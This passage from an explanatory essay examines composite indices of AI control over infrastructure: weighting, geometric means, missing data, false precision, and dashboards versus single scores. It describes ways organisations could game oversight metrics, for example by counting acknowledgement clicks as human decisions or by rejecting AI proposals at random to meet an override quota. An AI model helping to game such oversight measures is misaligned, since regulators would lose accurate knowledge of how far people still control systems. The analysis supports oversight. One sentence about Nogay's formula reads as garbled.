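| | AI share | Concentration | Correlated behaviour | Difficulty of taking control back | Equal weights | AI share weighted 70%, others 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 68 |
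| Country B | 30 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 55 | 40 |

Country B looks worse with equal weights, and Country A looks worse when the AI share has the most weight. Data can't determine the right weights, because they depend on whether one worries more about AI making many decisions or about people being unable to reverse a few.

Researchers can at least test whether the choice of weights matters. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) includes an index of governments' legal powers against misinformation, with weights from 1 for ordering a correction to 5 for imprisonment. Replacing these with equal weights produced the same regional pattern. This supports comparisons between regions, but individual countries could still have changed rank, and the report advises against reading the index as a precise ranking.

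An index can unintentionally give one factor extra weight by including several measures of it. If an index of AI control included the HHI by developer, by model and by cloud host, it would count concentration three times, even if each figure had the same nominal weight as the AI share. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2005) therefore stresses that statisticians should examine how the indicators relate to one another before adding them up.

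The type of average also affects the combined score. In an ordinary average, a high score can make up for a low one. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which rates what AI systems can do, uses a weighted geometric mean instead. With equal weights, this multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so a zero on any one makes the total zero.

The right method depends on whether every part is necessary for the thing being measured. Multiplication works when every part is. A geometric mean therefore suits the five things a clinic needs to take back its server, because a clinic that completely lacks one of them should score zero. But if Country A reduced its difficulty of taking control back from 10 to 0, a geometric mean would cut its total from about 24 to zero, even though AI would still make most of the decisions. Nogay's formula fails for a login service because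 AI can control one without physical penetration.

### Missing data and gaming

Organisations are most likely to lack figures on reversibility, because they have to test their staff to get them. Suppose a hosting company would score 60 for AI share, 40 for concentration, 40 for correlated behaviour and 100 for difficulty of taking control back, an average of 60. If the company never tests its staff and the index averages only the available scores, its average improves to about 47.

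Treating missing figures as the worst possible score would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize a small clinic that can't afford the test. It would be fairer to publish the range of possible scores. The company's score must be between 35 and 60, depending on the missing figure, and a wide range would show that somebody should run the test.

Missing data can distort comparisons between countries too. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) relies on public evidence and acknowledges that differences in what is available may affect its results. A country that publishes all its work could therefore look better than one that does the same work without publishing it. The index had an independent statistical audit before publication, but checking the calculations can't fill gaps in the public evidence. The index also records whether measures such as laws and government programmes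 exist, not whether they work.

Organisations can also lower their measured AI share by changing what they count as a decision. Suppose AI makes 950 of a company's 1,000 daily decisions, an AI share of 95%. If staff must now click a button to acknowledge 1,000 routine status messages a day, and the company counts each click as a human decision, the AI share falls to 47.5%, even though nobody has gained any control over the servers.

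Sahoo's index could be gamed in a similar way. It counts human oversight as meaningful only if the person has the authority to override the AI and does so more often than a minimum rate. A company could meet the minimum by telling reviewers to reject one proposal in fifty at random. Careful reviewers of an excellent AI, meanwhile, might fail because they had little to reject. Testing reviewers with planted errors is harder to game, provided they don't know which proposals are fake.

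### False precision

The Delegation Curve reports its score, 45.8, to a tenth of a point, but the score depends partly on how the project scales its indicators. For counts, such as the number of approved medical AI products, the project has to set a cap that corresponds to 100. If there were 1,000 products, a cap of 2,000 would give a score of 50, and a cap of 4,000 would give 25. If this were one of three equally weighted indicators in one of nine equally weighted areas, the choice between those caps would change the overall score by about 0.9 points.

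It is also unclear what the 45.8 is a percentage of. According to thinkwright, the score isn't a literal share of human decisions, but a listing of the same project, Svelte Themes' *Delegation Curve*, describes it as "a single number tracking what percentage of consequential decisions are made by AI". A lay reader of that description would reasonably conclude that AI makes nearly half of all important decisions.

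The listing compares the score to the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Another laboratory can measure carbon dioxide independently, in parts per million, but it would have to adopt the same indicators, caps and weights to measure the Delegation Curve.

The way a score is presented can also change its message, as the Joint Research Centre warns. The rise from 37.7 to 45.8 is an increase of more than a fifth in about a year, and it moves the score from the project's "nominal" band to its "elevated" band, which starts at 40. The new score could also be described as less than halfway up the scale.

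Publishing the index's uncertainty would help. If each of four equally weighted scores could be wrong by 20 points in either direction, and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in their average is about 10 points. If the scores all come from the same companies and are wrong in the same direction, the uncertainty stays at 20 points. The second case seems more realistic for AI infrastructure, where a few vendors supply so many of the figures.

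### One number or several

Despite these problems, indices have advantages. Kim and colleagues argue that democracies need to track shifts in power to prevent any group from becoming dominant, and that single measures can attract attention that long reports don't. They point to the Human Development Index, which encouraged governments to consider health and education as well as income. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles et al., 2022) quotes the OECD's view that such indicators will remain in use despite their "many deficiencies" because they are useful.

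An index can also limit selective reporting. A company with a dozen separate figures can advertise whichever looks best, but it has less room to do so if an outside body combines them under fixed rules. The weights at least make priorities explicit, so others can argue about them. The OECD bases each of its composite indices on an agreed concept, consults expert groups about the variables and weights, and tests the results statistically. There is not yet an agreed concept of AI control of infrastructure.

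The main argument for separate figures is that changes in them require different responses. If concentration rises, a competition authority might block a merger. If staff fail an exercise, the organisation needs training or a better fallback. Nobody could tell which response was needed from a combined index that rose from 50 to 60, and the index could stay at 50 while staff lost skills if competition improved enough to offset the loss.

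*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), a study of how to share the profits of automation, recommends a dashboard for economic policy instead of "one falsely precise national score". Different public bodies would be responsible for different series, each with its methods and uncertainty. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion because investment, adoption, robots, electricity use and jobs appear in different kinds of statistics, and no single indicator covers them all.

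*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives an example of separate figures for delegated decisions. It proposes that leading AI companies report how far AI agents run their research. Each type of task would get an automation level from 0 to 5, with a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task. Companies would also report the share of planted flawed proposals that staff override, and describe any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

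The same design would suit infrastructure better than most of the indices, and its flag could be adapted to combine figures without averaging them. A regulator could mark a service for attention only if AI settles most of its decisions, its failure would do serious harm, and its staff failed their last exercise without the AI. A good score on some unrelated measure then couldn't hide the problem. The regulator would still have to decide what counts as "most" and "serious", and a service just below a limit would go unmarked. But anyone could see why a service was marked and what it would have to change to remove the mark.
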